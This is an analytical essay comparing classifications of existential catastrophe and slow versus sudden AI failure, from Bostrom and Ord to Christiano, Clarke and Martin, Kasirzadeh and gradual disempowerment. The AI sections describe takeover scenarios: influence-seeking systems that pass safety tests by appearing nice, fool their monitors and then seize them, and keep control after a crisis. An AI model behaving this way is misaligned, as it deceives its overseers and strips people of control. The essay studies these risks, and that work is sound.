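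This explains Bostrom's surprising claim that, for practical purposes, "we need not worry about subsequent ruination", which is true largely because of how he separates the classes. People today can influence what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches it with the best possible prospects, which is the same as avoiding the other three classes. If they could remove the seeds of a later disaster, those seeds would be a flaw in the starting conditions, and the disaster would belong under flawed realization.

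He also expects subsequent ruination to be improbable. A disaster on one planet could not kill a population spread over many self-sustaining colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a mature civilization would have superintelligent advice. If lasting success requires coordination, it would also be good at that, because a civilization that wasn't would already count as flawed. These reasons justify more confidence about accidents than about aliens, who might be just as clever and could follow people from one colony to the next.

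Bostrom keeps the class for estimating the value of the future, because even a danger that nobody can reduce affects how much other work is worth. If half of all civilizations that started well were later ruined before achieving much, preventing extinction today would be worth about half as much as if none were.

Some cases are hard to classify as either ephemeral realization or subsequent ruination. Suppose a civilization starts well but has a one-in-three chance of splitting into factions whose competition destroys everything it cares about. It was never "doomed to degenerate", as the definition of ephemeral realization requires, so if the split comes, the outcome looks like subsequent ruination. Yet the founders could have lowered the odds. Bostrom's advice to seek the best possible prospects covers this danger, but a reader who remembered only that subsequent ruination needs no attention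 might ignore the danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI step by step, instead quotes his 2002 warning that near-term choices matter even for a slow whimper.

### Which classes need a moral judgement

According to Bostrom, extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. An observer can find out whether intelligent life has died out, or how advanced its technology is, without an ethical theory. "Dismally" flawed, however, means that a civilization can realise only a small part of the value it might have had. An observer who knew every physical fact about a rich society of unconscious machines would still have to decide whether such a society is worth anything before classifying it.

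He thinks the evaluative classes remain usable because some cases are clear. Almost everyone would call it a failure if a small population led miserable lives in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers went unused. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A jar of pebbles is plainly not a democracy, but classifying some governments means taking a position on what democracy requires.

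Uncertainty about values can be a source of risk that better engineering would not remove. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity whatever future it wishes for. Even if everybody agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked desirable at the time but was dismally flawed.

The descriptive criteria can be used to classify an outcome without deciding whether it is bad. A historian could establish that a society had stopped developing without thinking this was bad. Bostrom partly concedes this point about extinction. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though particular cases would be fairly benign according to some theories of value, and he says that the definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

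### Ord's three endings

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but has taken "a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

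Ord divides dystopias by who wants them, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a *desired* dystopia, most people want it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples, including a world that never recognises a serious form of injustice and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

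In an *undesired* dystopia, people are trapped in a system that nobody wants. The EA Forum entry illustrates this with a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander. In it, every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either of these rules. They all hate the system, but each complies because he expects the others to enforce it.

In Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, competitors similarly give up what they value because others will overtake them if they don't. But the EA Forum entry uses his unconscious outsourcers as an example of a desired dystopia. Both classifications have some merit. Each upload may be glad to outsource one more task, even though none of them wants the world that results. By the end, there may be nobody left who can want or hate anything, in which case the question of who desires the dystopia has no answer.

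Ord's scheme has no separate class for stagnation. A permanent fall to pre-industrial life is an unrecoverable collapse, but a permanent plateau above that level has to be classed as a dystopia, even if life on it is pleasant. Convergence Analysis quotes him as accepting that merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate a child, who may not suffer for years but has lost most of what they could have become. The comparison makes the loss easier to see, but "a terrible form" is still hard to apply to a comfortable world.

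### Can a whimper be a single decisive event?

Ord's single decisive event can still begin a slow decline, if nobody can reverse the decline after that moment. When he discusses climate change, in passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that people may lock in a disaster now that arrives much later, and that the time of the catastrophe would then be now. His estimates for the next hundred years likewise count the chance of passing "the point of no return" within that period.

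Many whimpers can satisfy this condition. In an ephemeral realization, the decisive event would be the failure to form a singleton at the last opportunity, and the decline could take a million years after that. Greaves describes a case in which hardly anyone recognises the decisive event. AI has made a world dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps organising resistance. She finds it natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that any later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it.

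A whimper made up of many small losses is different. Suppose that a hundred separate events each destroy 2 per cent of the future's remaining expected value. Together they destroy about 87 per cent of the original expected value (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Greaves suggests that definitions based on expected value might require a catastrophe to remove 90 per cent of it, or 50 per cent, and no single event in the series comes near either threshold.

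One of her candidate definitions can still cover this case. It says that an existential catastrophe has occurred between two times if the expected value of the future, measured by objective chances, has fallen by a large enough fraction. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the first thirty-five events would together be enough. In a passage that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* quotes, Ord contrasts a decisive event with "any combination of events that is bad in sum", so he would exclude the whole series, however much it destroyed. This is hard to justify from his own starting point, because he wants to prevent the destruction of potential, and the series destroys as much of it as a single event that removed 87 per cent.

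### Sorting by how the disaster happens

Sorting catastrophes by end state shows what humanity would lose, but gives little guidance on how to prevent the loss. A nuclear war and an engineered virus could both cause extinction, and preventing them would take quite different precautions. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war begin in entirely different ways, yet either might fill the sky with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests, so stored food would help against both.

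In "Classifying global catastrophic risks" (2018), Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and colleagues use such similarities to classify scenarios along three dimensions. The first is the critical system that the disaster damages, which may be anything from a physical process or the human body to an ecosystem or a society. The second is how the harm spreads around the world. The third is why people fail to prevent or limit it, which may be due to individuals, institutions or the lack of any institution able to act. Two scenarios that match on one dimension may benefit from the same research or policy, even if they have nothing else in common.

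Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, took their categories of hazard, vulnerability and exposure from the study of ordinary disasters. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and exposure is the number of people living near the fault. In "Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018), they argue that research on existential risk has paid too much attention to hazards. They sort vulnerabilities partly by how far people are responsible for them. These range from the human body's need for air and food to weaknesses that people create on purpose, as in nuclear deterrence, which works by leaving each side's cities open to attack.

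Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg followed disasters through time in "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" (2020). They ask how a disaster starts to cause damage, how it grows to a global scale, and how it reaches every last person. Prevention, response and resilience are the defences at these three stages. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is then

P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it is global).

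If each defence fails one time in ten, for example, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Halving the failure rate of any one defence halves that chance, so a cheap improvement to food stores may be worth as much as an expensive one to diplomacy. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

None of these schemes has a separate category for slow catastrophes, but all three can include some of them. In one hypothetical case, farming wears out the world's soil over two centuries, until a run of poor harvests kills most people and the survivors later die out.

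| Scheme | Sorts by | How it would describe the loss of soil |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | System damaged, means of spread, failure of prevention | Ecosystems and food supply fail because farmers everywhere use the same methods, and each government leaves the cost to the next |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Hazard, vulnerability, exposure | The vulnerability grows for two centuries, until an ordinary drought is hazard enough |
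| Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg | Origin, growth to global scale, reaching everyone | Prevention fails early, people have generations in which to respond, and the survivors lack the resources to hold out |

Liu, Lauta and Maas's typology fits this case most naturally. They call such disasters boring apocalypses because the contributing causes may look too ordinary for anyone to treat them as existential risks. They add that concentrating on spectacular hazards could even make humanity more vulnerable to less dramatic ones. But almost any social weakness might contribute to a collapse, and a government can't use a typology without probabilities to decide which weakness to repair first.

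The three-stage model describes the effect of slowness more precisely. A gradual disaster allows more time for a response, but only if people recognise it. If they noticed the loss of soil so late that the response failed half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the overall risk in the example above would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg also discuss underlying conditions that weaken the defences but don't kill everyone directly. A slow decay of public institutions would count as one of these in their scheme, and would matter because it made extinction more likely.

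A permanent world tyranny with healthy, well-fed subjects shows the limits of this approach. The three-stage model covers only extinction, so it leaves out the tyranny unless the tyranny affects the chance that everyone will die. Avin and colleagues' dimensions could perhaps describe its rise, but the critical system would have to be the political order, which is still working in this case. Explaining what is wrong with such a world requires comparing it with a better future, as Bostrom and Ord do.

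### The price of a peaceful plateau

That comparison depends on an ideal, and critics have objected to the one Bostrom chose. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in "Democratising Risk" (2021), argue that the leading approach to existential risk is "techno-utopian". They trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism, which gives the far future priority in today's decisions. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, draw on a wider range of approaches and give the public more of a say.

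The objection is strongest for permanent stagnation. Suppose that a billion people at a time live good lives on Earth for the next billion years, never approach technological maturity, and die out when the Sun grows too hot. Bostrom estimates that this would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, but that minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe could have at least 10⁵² lives. By that measure, the billion years on Earth would realise one part in 10³⁶ of humanity's potential, so stagnation would be almost as great a loss as extinction tomorrow. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the measure.

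Bostrom says at the outset that such sums assume a simplified version of one class of moral theories, in which the value of lives adds up and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He then argues that other outlooks also support preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society and the continuation of particular cultures. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically curtail that project. It would also frustrate many people's strong preferences, and letting it happen would betray a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Most people might also favour prevention if they discussed the matter carefully.

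These are good reasons to prevent extinction but weaker reasons to avoid a plateau. A stable society could pass on its inheritance, grow more just and keep its traditions alive for a very long time. Its scientists might run out of discoveries, which would matter to Adams, but his argument doesn't require people to fill the galaxy. If the world's population deliberated carefully and voted for the plateau, the democratic argument would support what Bostrom classifies as a catastrophe.

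Bostrom has a better reply in his discussion of keeping options open. He argues that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we should try to leave our successors wiser and more capable than we are and let them decide. A mature civilization could still choose a simple life on one planet, but a civilization stuck on a plateau would have no other option. This argument doesn't depend on any particular picture of utopia.

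The case for pursuing maturity depends on how likely humanity is to reach it safely. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay where it is and should use its fuel to escape the Earth's gravity. A critic may answer that humanity could still land. Let a lasting plateau be worth 1 and a mature civilization *V*, and let *q* be the chance that the attempt to reach maturity ends in ruin worth nothing. On expected value, the attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*V* > 1. Someone who thinks maturity would be a fifth better than the plateau should accept no more than a one-in-six chance of ruin. If *V* is 10³⁶, almost any risk is acceptable. People who agree about every technological danger can therefore disagree completely about whether to go on, and calling the plateau "stagnation" already favours going on.

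But disagreement about values affects the classes differently. Greaves points out that some people doubt whether premature extinction would be very bad, for instance because they care mainly about reducing suffering, or because of what humans do to other animals. Even they would probably count a permanent, technologically secured tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so Ord's enforced dystopia may be a more useful category for them than extinction.

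Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a different criticism in "Endgame Philosophy", the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They ask why Bostrom has not built genocide into his philosophy. They think it fits his own definition of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth.

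In 2002, Bostrom used genocide as his example of a local, terminal disaster. It is harder to place on the newer grid, whose single scale of scope runs from one person, through a region or group, to all future generations, with no position for a loss that is both local and permanent. Bostrom also remarks that the Holocaust and the world wars barely show up on a graph of world population, to explain that an existential catastrophe is bad because it destroys the future, not because it greatly reduces the population. Schuster and Woods could reply that a measure is incomplete if the Holocaust barely registers on it.

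Adams's view, which Bostrom quotes with approval, gives them some support. The project that Adams wants to protect includes particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity", and the destruction of a people permanently removes one of those traditions. But the rest of humanity might still reach maturity and use it well, and then none of Bostrom's four classes would apply. Convergence Analysis proposes the term "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting losses that leave most of humanity's potential intact, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

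## Sudden and slow failure in typologies made for AI

Bostrom's 2013 classes and Ord's 2020 classes apply to catastrophes of every kind. From 2019 onwards, several researchers made typologies for AI alone, and most of these contrast a sudden failure with a slow one. The slow failure begins earlier than Bostrom's whimper and ends differently, although the contrast resembles his and one version uses two of his words.

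### Christiano's whimper

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), then a researcher at OpenAI, described a slow AI catastrophe, "going out with a whimper", and a sudden one, "going out with a bang". Both scenarios assume that researchers have failed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano thought the stock picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious machine surprises its makers and soon dominates everybody else, was probably wrong.

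Christiano's account of slow failure starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to advance easily measured goals much faster than the others.

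People already use measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit, reported crime and wealth on paper. These work fairly well as long as nobody pursues them too hard. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and a system that searches widely enough will find both. Investors may own increasingly profitable companies while automated advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

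For a while, people notice such failures and correct them with better measures and improvised rules. Later the corrections become too complicated for them, and they hand that job to automated systems as well. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong, because many of them really are getting richer and the systems are good at creating an appearance of prosperity. By the time civilization spreads through the stars, present human values are only one rather weak influence on it.

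### Christiano's bang

The sudden story concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake or for some further goal. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that understands its situation and wants influence will also score well, because a good score is how it gets people to use it. Designers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that wants what they intended.

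Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It might do so often, because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Testing could make matters worse. Christiano warns that rewarding systems for seeming nice can select for the ones that are best at seeming nice. As an invented example, suppose that one system in ten seeks influence, and that these systems pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time because they are trying to. Honest systems pass 90 per cent of the time because they make mistakes. If developers discard every system that fails, 11 per cent of those left seek influence after one test and 22 per cent after ten.

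Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could still replace them. Eventually, society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack would then make a few systems fail, pushing others into conditions they never met in training. The influence-seekers would now gain more from holding power after the breakdown than from cooperating with the old institutions. The same crisis would change these incentives for each of them, so they would not need to have coordinated in advance.

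*What failure looks like* also includes a version without any violence. Military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens, because the automated institution beneath them no longer does what they say. They try to respond, but the other institutions they have to work through have the same fault.

Christiano uses "bang" and "whimper" differently from Bostrom in 2002. Bostrom's bang required intelligent life to die out, whereas Christiano's leaves powerful machines in charge, and he does not say that they kill everybody. Under Bostrom's definitions, it might be a bang, a crunch or a shriek. Christiano's whimper happens to ordinary people in an economy much like today's, which would usually make it a crunch. He doesn't mention Bostrom's classes, and may have had only Eliot's line in mind.

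Both stories also begin with useful AI systems spreading through the economy for years, so somebody living through that period could not tell which failure was under way. Christiano thinks entrenched influence-seekers could rapidly turn the slow failure into the sudden one.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), published a month before Christiano's post, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised a different division. Analysts commonly sorted AI's dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it.

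Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war.

One way to recognise a structural cause is to imagine replacing the malicious user or careless engineer with somebody better. If the danger stays much the same, the situation is causing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the avalanche.

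The influence runs in both directions. AI might help a state track its rival's missile submarines, and the rival, fearing that it could no longer retaliate, might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. This would raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Competition can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

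Structural risks can be sudden. The nuclear example could build up for a decade and end in an afternoon. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, points out that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accident. The Uber crash, for example, was also an accident. One could keep the label for cases where structural causes are especially important, but the boundary would then be vague. Most disasters involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so the structural perspective is more useful for finding causes that the other two miss than for classifying disasters.

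### Seven takeovers and three variables

By 2021, researchers had described so many ways for AI to take over that it was hard to see how they were related. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven of them, including both of Christiano's. They defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future, and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Three variables were enough to tell the seven apart:

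- speed, meaning whether AI abilities jump far ahead of the previous trend in a very short time
- polarity, meaning whether one system takes over or many do
- alignment, meaning what the systems want and how they came to want it.

Alignment can fail in two ways. In an outer failure, the developers train a system towards the wrong objective, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. In an inner failure, the system ends up with a goal other than its training objective, whether or not that objective was right. Humans are a common illustration of inner failure, because evolution selected them for spreading their genes but they care about many other things.

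| Scenario | Jump in ability | Systems | Failure of alignment | How people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner | One system becomes superintelligent and takes over |
| Flash economy | Yes | Many | Outer | Machines run all industry within two years, then gradually use up what people need to live |
| Christiano's slow failure | No | Many | Outer | Human goals gradually lose their influence |
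| Another alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer | Systems make the world look good to their monitors, then seize the monitors |
| Production Web | No | Many | Outer | Systems maximise output and consume resources that people need |
| Christiano's sudden failure | No | Many | Inner | Automation breaks down in a crisis, and the systems keep control |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive lead | No | One | Outer or inner | One system pulls ahead of the rest and defeats them |

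Clarke and Martin use "speed" to mean how quickly AI becomes capable, which is different from how quickly causes build up, how quickly people suffer and how soon the outcome becomes irreversible. In the flash economy, AI's abilities jump within months, but people die out gradually as water, farmland and oxygen are depleted. In Christiano's sudden failure, AI's abilities grow without any jump, but the breakdown may be over quickly. Expecting AI to improve smoothly is therefore no reason to rule out a sudden catastrophe.

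Three of the slow scenarios differ mainly in how crude the machines' objective is. Christiano's slow failure involves rich measures of human welfare, so the systems have to keep the world looking good in many ways at once, and Clarke and Martin give perhaps even odds that they leave some people alive. In the Production Web, devised by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, the objective is simply output, and human extinction is the only likely result. Better measures make the outcome milder and postpone the point of no return, but they also mean fewer of the small early disasters that might have alarmed people into acting. Christiano had made the same point about his sudden failure, arguing that a society that deals efficiently with every minor fault may never see a medium-sized one.

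Besides the three main variables, Clarke and Martin list others that matter for prevention, such as competitive pressure, how similar the systems are, and when and how a takeover becomes irreversible. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, the takeover becomes irreversible once the machine has finished improving itself, but they find no discrete point of irreversibility in Christiano's slow failure.

### Decisive and accumulative hypotheses

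Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the contrast differently in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first circulated in 2024 and later published in *Philosophical Studies*. Under her decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

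She uses systems analysis, the study of how effects spread through connected parts, to distinguish decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe starts with a single superintelligence, reaches every important part of society and accelerates unchecked. An accumulative one starts with many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only some parts of society, and becomes dangerous when their effects reinforce each other.

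Her main example is "the perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

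A shock can cause a society to collapse even if it is no larger than the shocks the society has already survived. Suppose that a society can absorb a shock of size 10, that this capacity falls by 0.2 every year, and that a shock of size 5 arrives every ten years. The society survives the first shock, when its capacity is 8, and the second, when it is 6, but collapses at the third, when it is 4. Preventing the third shock would only have postponed the collapse by a decade unless somebody also stopped the decline.

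Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the way COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because survivors might rebuild with whatever knowledge and machinery remained. To argue for permanence, one needs something like Bostrom's exhausted mines, or a weapon that people can't forget how to make. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so her model can help people choose what to monitor but not judge how close a society is to disaster.

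### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could be disempowered without a trigger or a collapse. They call humanity disempowered when people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people influence them explicitly, through means such as votes and consumer choices, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas.

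In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI replaces that work, most people will lose their income and firms will lose much of their reason to make what people want, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a model of automation in which wages rise for a time before they collapse, so the early signs may be misleading.

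The closest precedent is governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and often give them less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also give its citizens less say, and with automated police and soldiers it would not have to worry about its forces refusing orders. Redistribution could feed everyone, but people would then rely on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

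Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom had made nearly the same distinction between hobbyists who fall behind and hobbyists who die out, but he left open whether falling behind would amount to a whimper. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living declines.

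The argument for gradual disempowerment differs most from Christiano's in what it assumes about AI systems. His stories happen if people fail to make systems that do what their operators want. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system followed its instructions, because the harm comes from what firms and governments have reason to ask for. Someone confident that engineers will make AI systems do what their operators want can dismiss both of Christiano's stories, but would need another reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment.

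### Typologies of 2025 and 2026

More recent work has begun to treat the slow failures as one class. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by dimensions that include whether anyone intends it, whether one agent or many cause it, and whether its causes follow a simple chain. It classifies "gradual loss of control" as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, and recommends managing much of this risk downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

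The entry defines its class much as Kasirzadeh defines hers, with disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. But the pathway it models, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive, comes from the literature on gradual disempowerment and requires no critical event. The two processes call for different precautions. Spare power stations and food reserves might save a fragile society from a blackout, but they would do little for people who had lost their economic role in a society that was working smoothly.

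*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues, because both assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption deserves scrutiny, particularly in Kasirzadeh's case. If markets, power grids and governments were falling apart, AI might stop improving too, and the build-up of harm might then slow before it reached the point of collapse.

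### Four slow failures compared

The four best-developed accounts begin in different societies and take different things away from people.

| Account | Starting point | What drives the decline | What people lose | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's whimper | A posthuman civilization | Competition that penalises unproductive activities | The things we value | Value disappears, or nearly does |
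| Christiano's slow failure | A society like today's | Optimisation of what is easy to measure | Control over society's direction | Human values survive as a weak influence |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | A society like today's | Many separate harms that reinforce each other | Resilience, then civilization | A shock brings permanent collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | A society like today's | Replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state | Influence, and perhaps subsistence | Permanent powerlessness, possibly extinction |

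Loss of control and loss of value can occur separately. In Bostrom's account, the uploads make their own decisions to the end but may still lose everything of value. In Christiano's, people lose control, but how bad this is depends on what the machines do with it. He admits that people could reasonably disagree about whether the machines' long-term purposes would be so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Applying a conclusion about one kind of loss to the other therefore requires further argument.

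Kasirzadeh's ending is the closest of the four to a crunch. Her scenario builds up slowly but moves quickly once the power fails, so her accumulative catastrophe would count as sudden if "sudden" and "slow" described the final disaster instead of its causes.

Bostrom's 2002 paper covers slow as well as sudden catastrophes, though readers of this literature could easily conclude that he recognised only sudden ones. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* takes him as a representative of the conventional view and quotes his passage about a superintelligence annihilating humankind, which is a bang. She adds that not everybody who writes on the subject shares that view. Bostrom's paper also contains the crunch in which a static society stops progress, and an eleven-step appendix on gradual decline. He wrote that the risk of "evolution into oblivion", along with the spread of nanotechnology,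 might require a coordinated global strategy more than nuclear weapons do.

The impression fits what Bostrom wrote about a single superintelligence, since his takeovers by a machine, an upload or a small group of owners all depend on a sudden gain in power, but it is wrong about his classification. The later writers added a slow failure that could start now, among ordinary people and companies, without uploads or a posthuman civilization.

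### One case under every scheme

One example shows how much these schemes differ. Suppose that over forty years, competing firms hand their decisions to AI systems, and no system ever attacks anyone. At first the systems recommend suppliers, and managers approve the choice. Firms whose managers check everything are slower and lose customers, so they stop checking or close. Later, the systems decide what to build, whom to hire and where to invest, mostly by dealing with other firms' systems. The law still requires human directors, but they sign whatever they are given.

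If the share of important decisions that people really make falls by 7 per cent a year, it is 48 per cent after ten years and about 5 per cent after forty. No year looks very different from the one before. In the basic version, people remain alive and comfortable but never regain control, and the firms use the world's resources in ways nobody would have chosen.

| Scheme | Classification | What would change it |
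|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Crunch | A shriek if the machine economy counts as posthuman; a whimper only if people were posthuman before it began |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Unconsummated realization | Plateauing if the firms never reach technological maturity |
| Ord | Unrecoverable dystopia, probably undesired | A desired dystopia if most people want to live this way |
| Avin and colleagues | Damage to the political and economic order, spread by markets, with no institution able to restrain every firm | A body that could bind all firms |
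| Liu, Lauta and Maas | A growing vulnerability | A hazard that exploits it |
| Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg | Outside the model | Included if it makes extinction more likely |
| Christiano | Whimper | The bloodless form of his bang if the systems seek influence for themselves |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structural risk | Partly misuse if some owners deliberately use the systems to do harm |
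| Clarke and Martin | Slow takeover by many systems with an outer failure, most like the Production Web | No takeover if the systems' goals are acceptable by human standards |
| Kasirzadeh | Neither hypothesis | Accumulative if a shock then causes permanent collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Relative disempowerment | Absolute if people can no longer meet basic needs |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* | Gradual loss of control | A different class if somebody intends the result |

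Kasirzadeh's row is the most surprising, because she argues in her paper that slow risks should be taken seriously. The case is neither decisive, since nothing abrupt happens, nor accumulative, since nothing collapses. It would still be an existential catastrophe under the general definition she adopts, an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Her two hypotheses therefore leave room for a third, in which society continues to function but no longer serves people.

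The classification changes again if the firms instead bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford food, and the last people die after two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues would call this absolute disempowerment, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's model would now apply. The 2002 scheme would have no class for it if the machines did not count as posthuman, because the extinction was not sudden. The first forty years are the same in both versions, so a government watching them could not tell which classification would eventually apply.

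It would also struggle to tell when its chance to intervene had gone. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people delegated their work to roughly 100 billion AI "employees", it would be too late to turn back. People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the machines could stop them from reversing the change. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. In this case, these measures would rise smoothly for forty years, but the point of no return would depend on whether people could still run the firms themselves. They might lose that ability early, because few will spend years learning a job that they expect a machine to take. The last people able to take over the AI systems' share of the decisions could retire while humans were still making half of them.

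## How far AI safety work has concentrated on sudden catastrophe

When Bostrom introduced his new classes, he complained that most discussion of existential risk had "focused exclusively" on the first, human extinction, though he gave no count of books or papers to support this. He thought the other three were comparably serious because each could also destroy most of the future's value. His complaint was about the kinds of catastrophe being studied, not their speed, so someone who took his advice might have moved from studying sudden extinction to studying sudden tyranny.

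In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh complains that the conventional discourse on AI risk "typically focuses on abrupt, dire events". One of the works she cites as an example is Bostrom's 2013 paper, which is an odd choice, since none of its four classes requires a sudden event. She also notes that the discussion was widening to include a growing number of scholars who did not necessarily hold the decisive view, and she names four works from 2022 to 2024 as examples.

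One of the four, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argues that existential risk researchers should consider less powerful AI systems, including those already in use, as well as hypothetical human-level ones. Considering more kinds of system is different from considering catastrophes that unfold at more speeds. A fairly weak system could contribute to a very abrupt catastrophe, for instance by giving a false warning of a missile attack.

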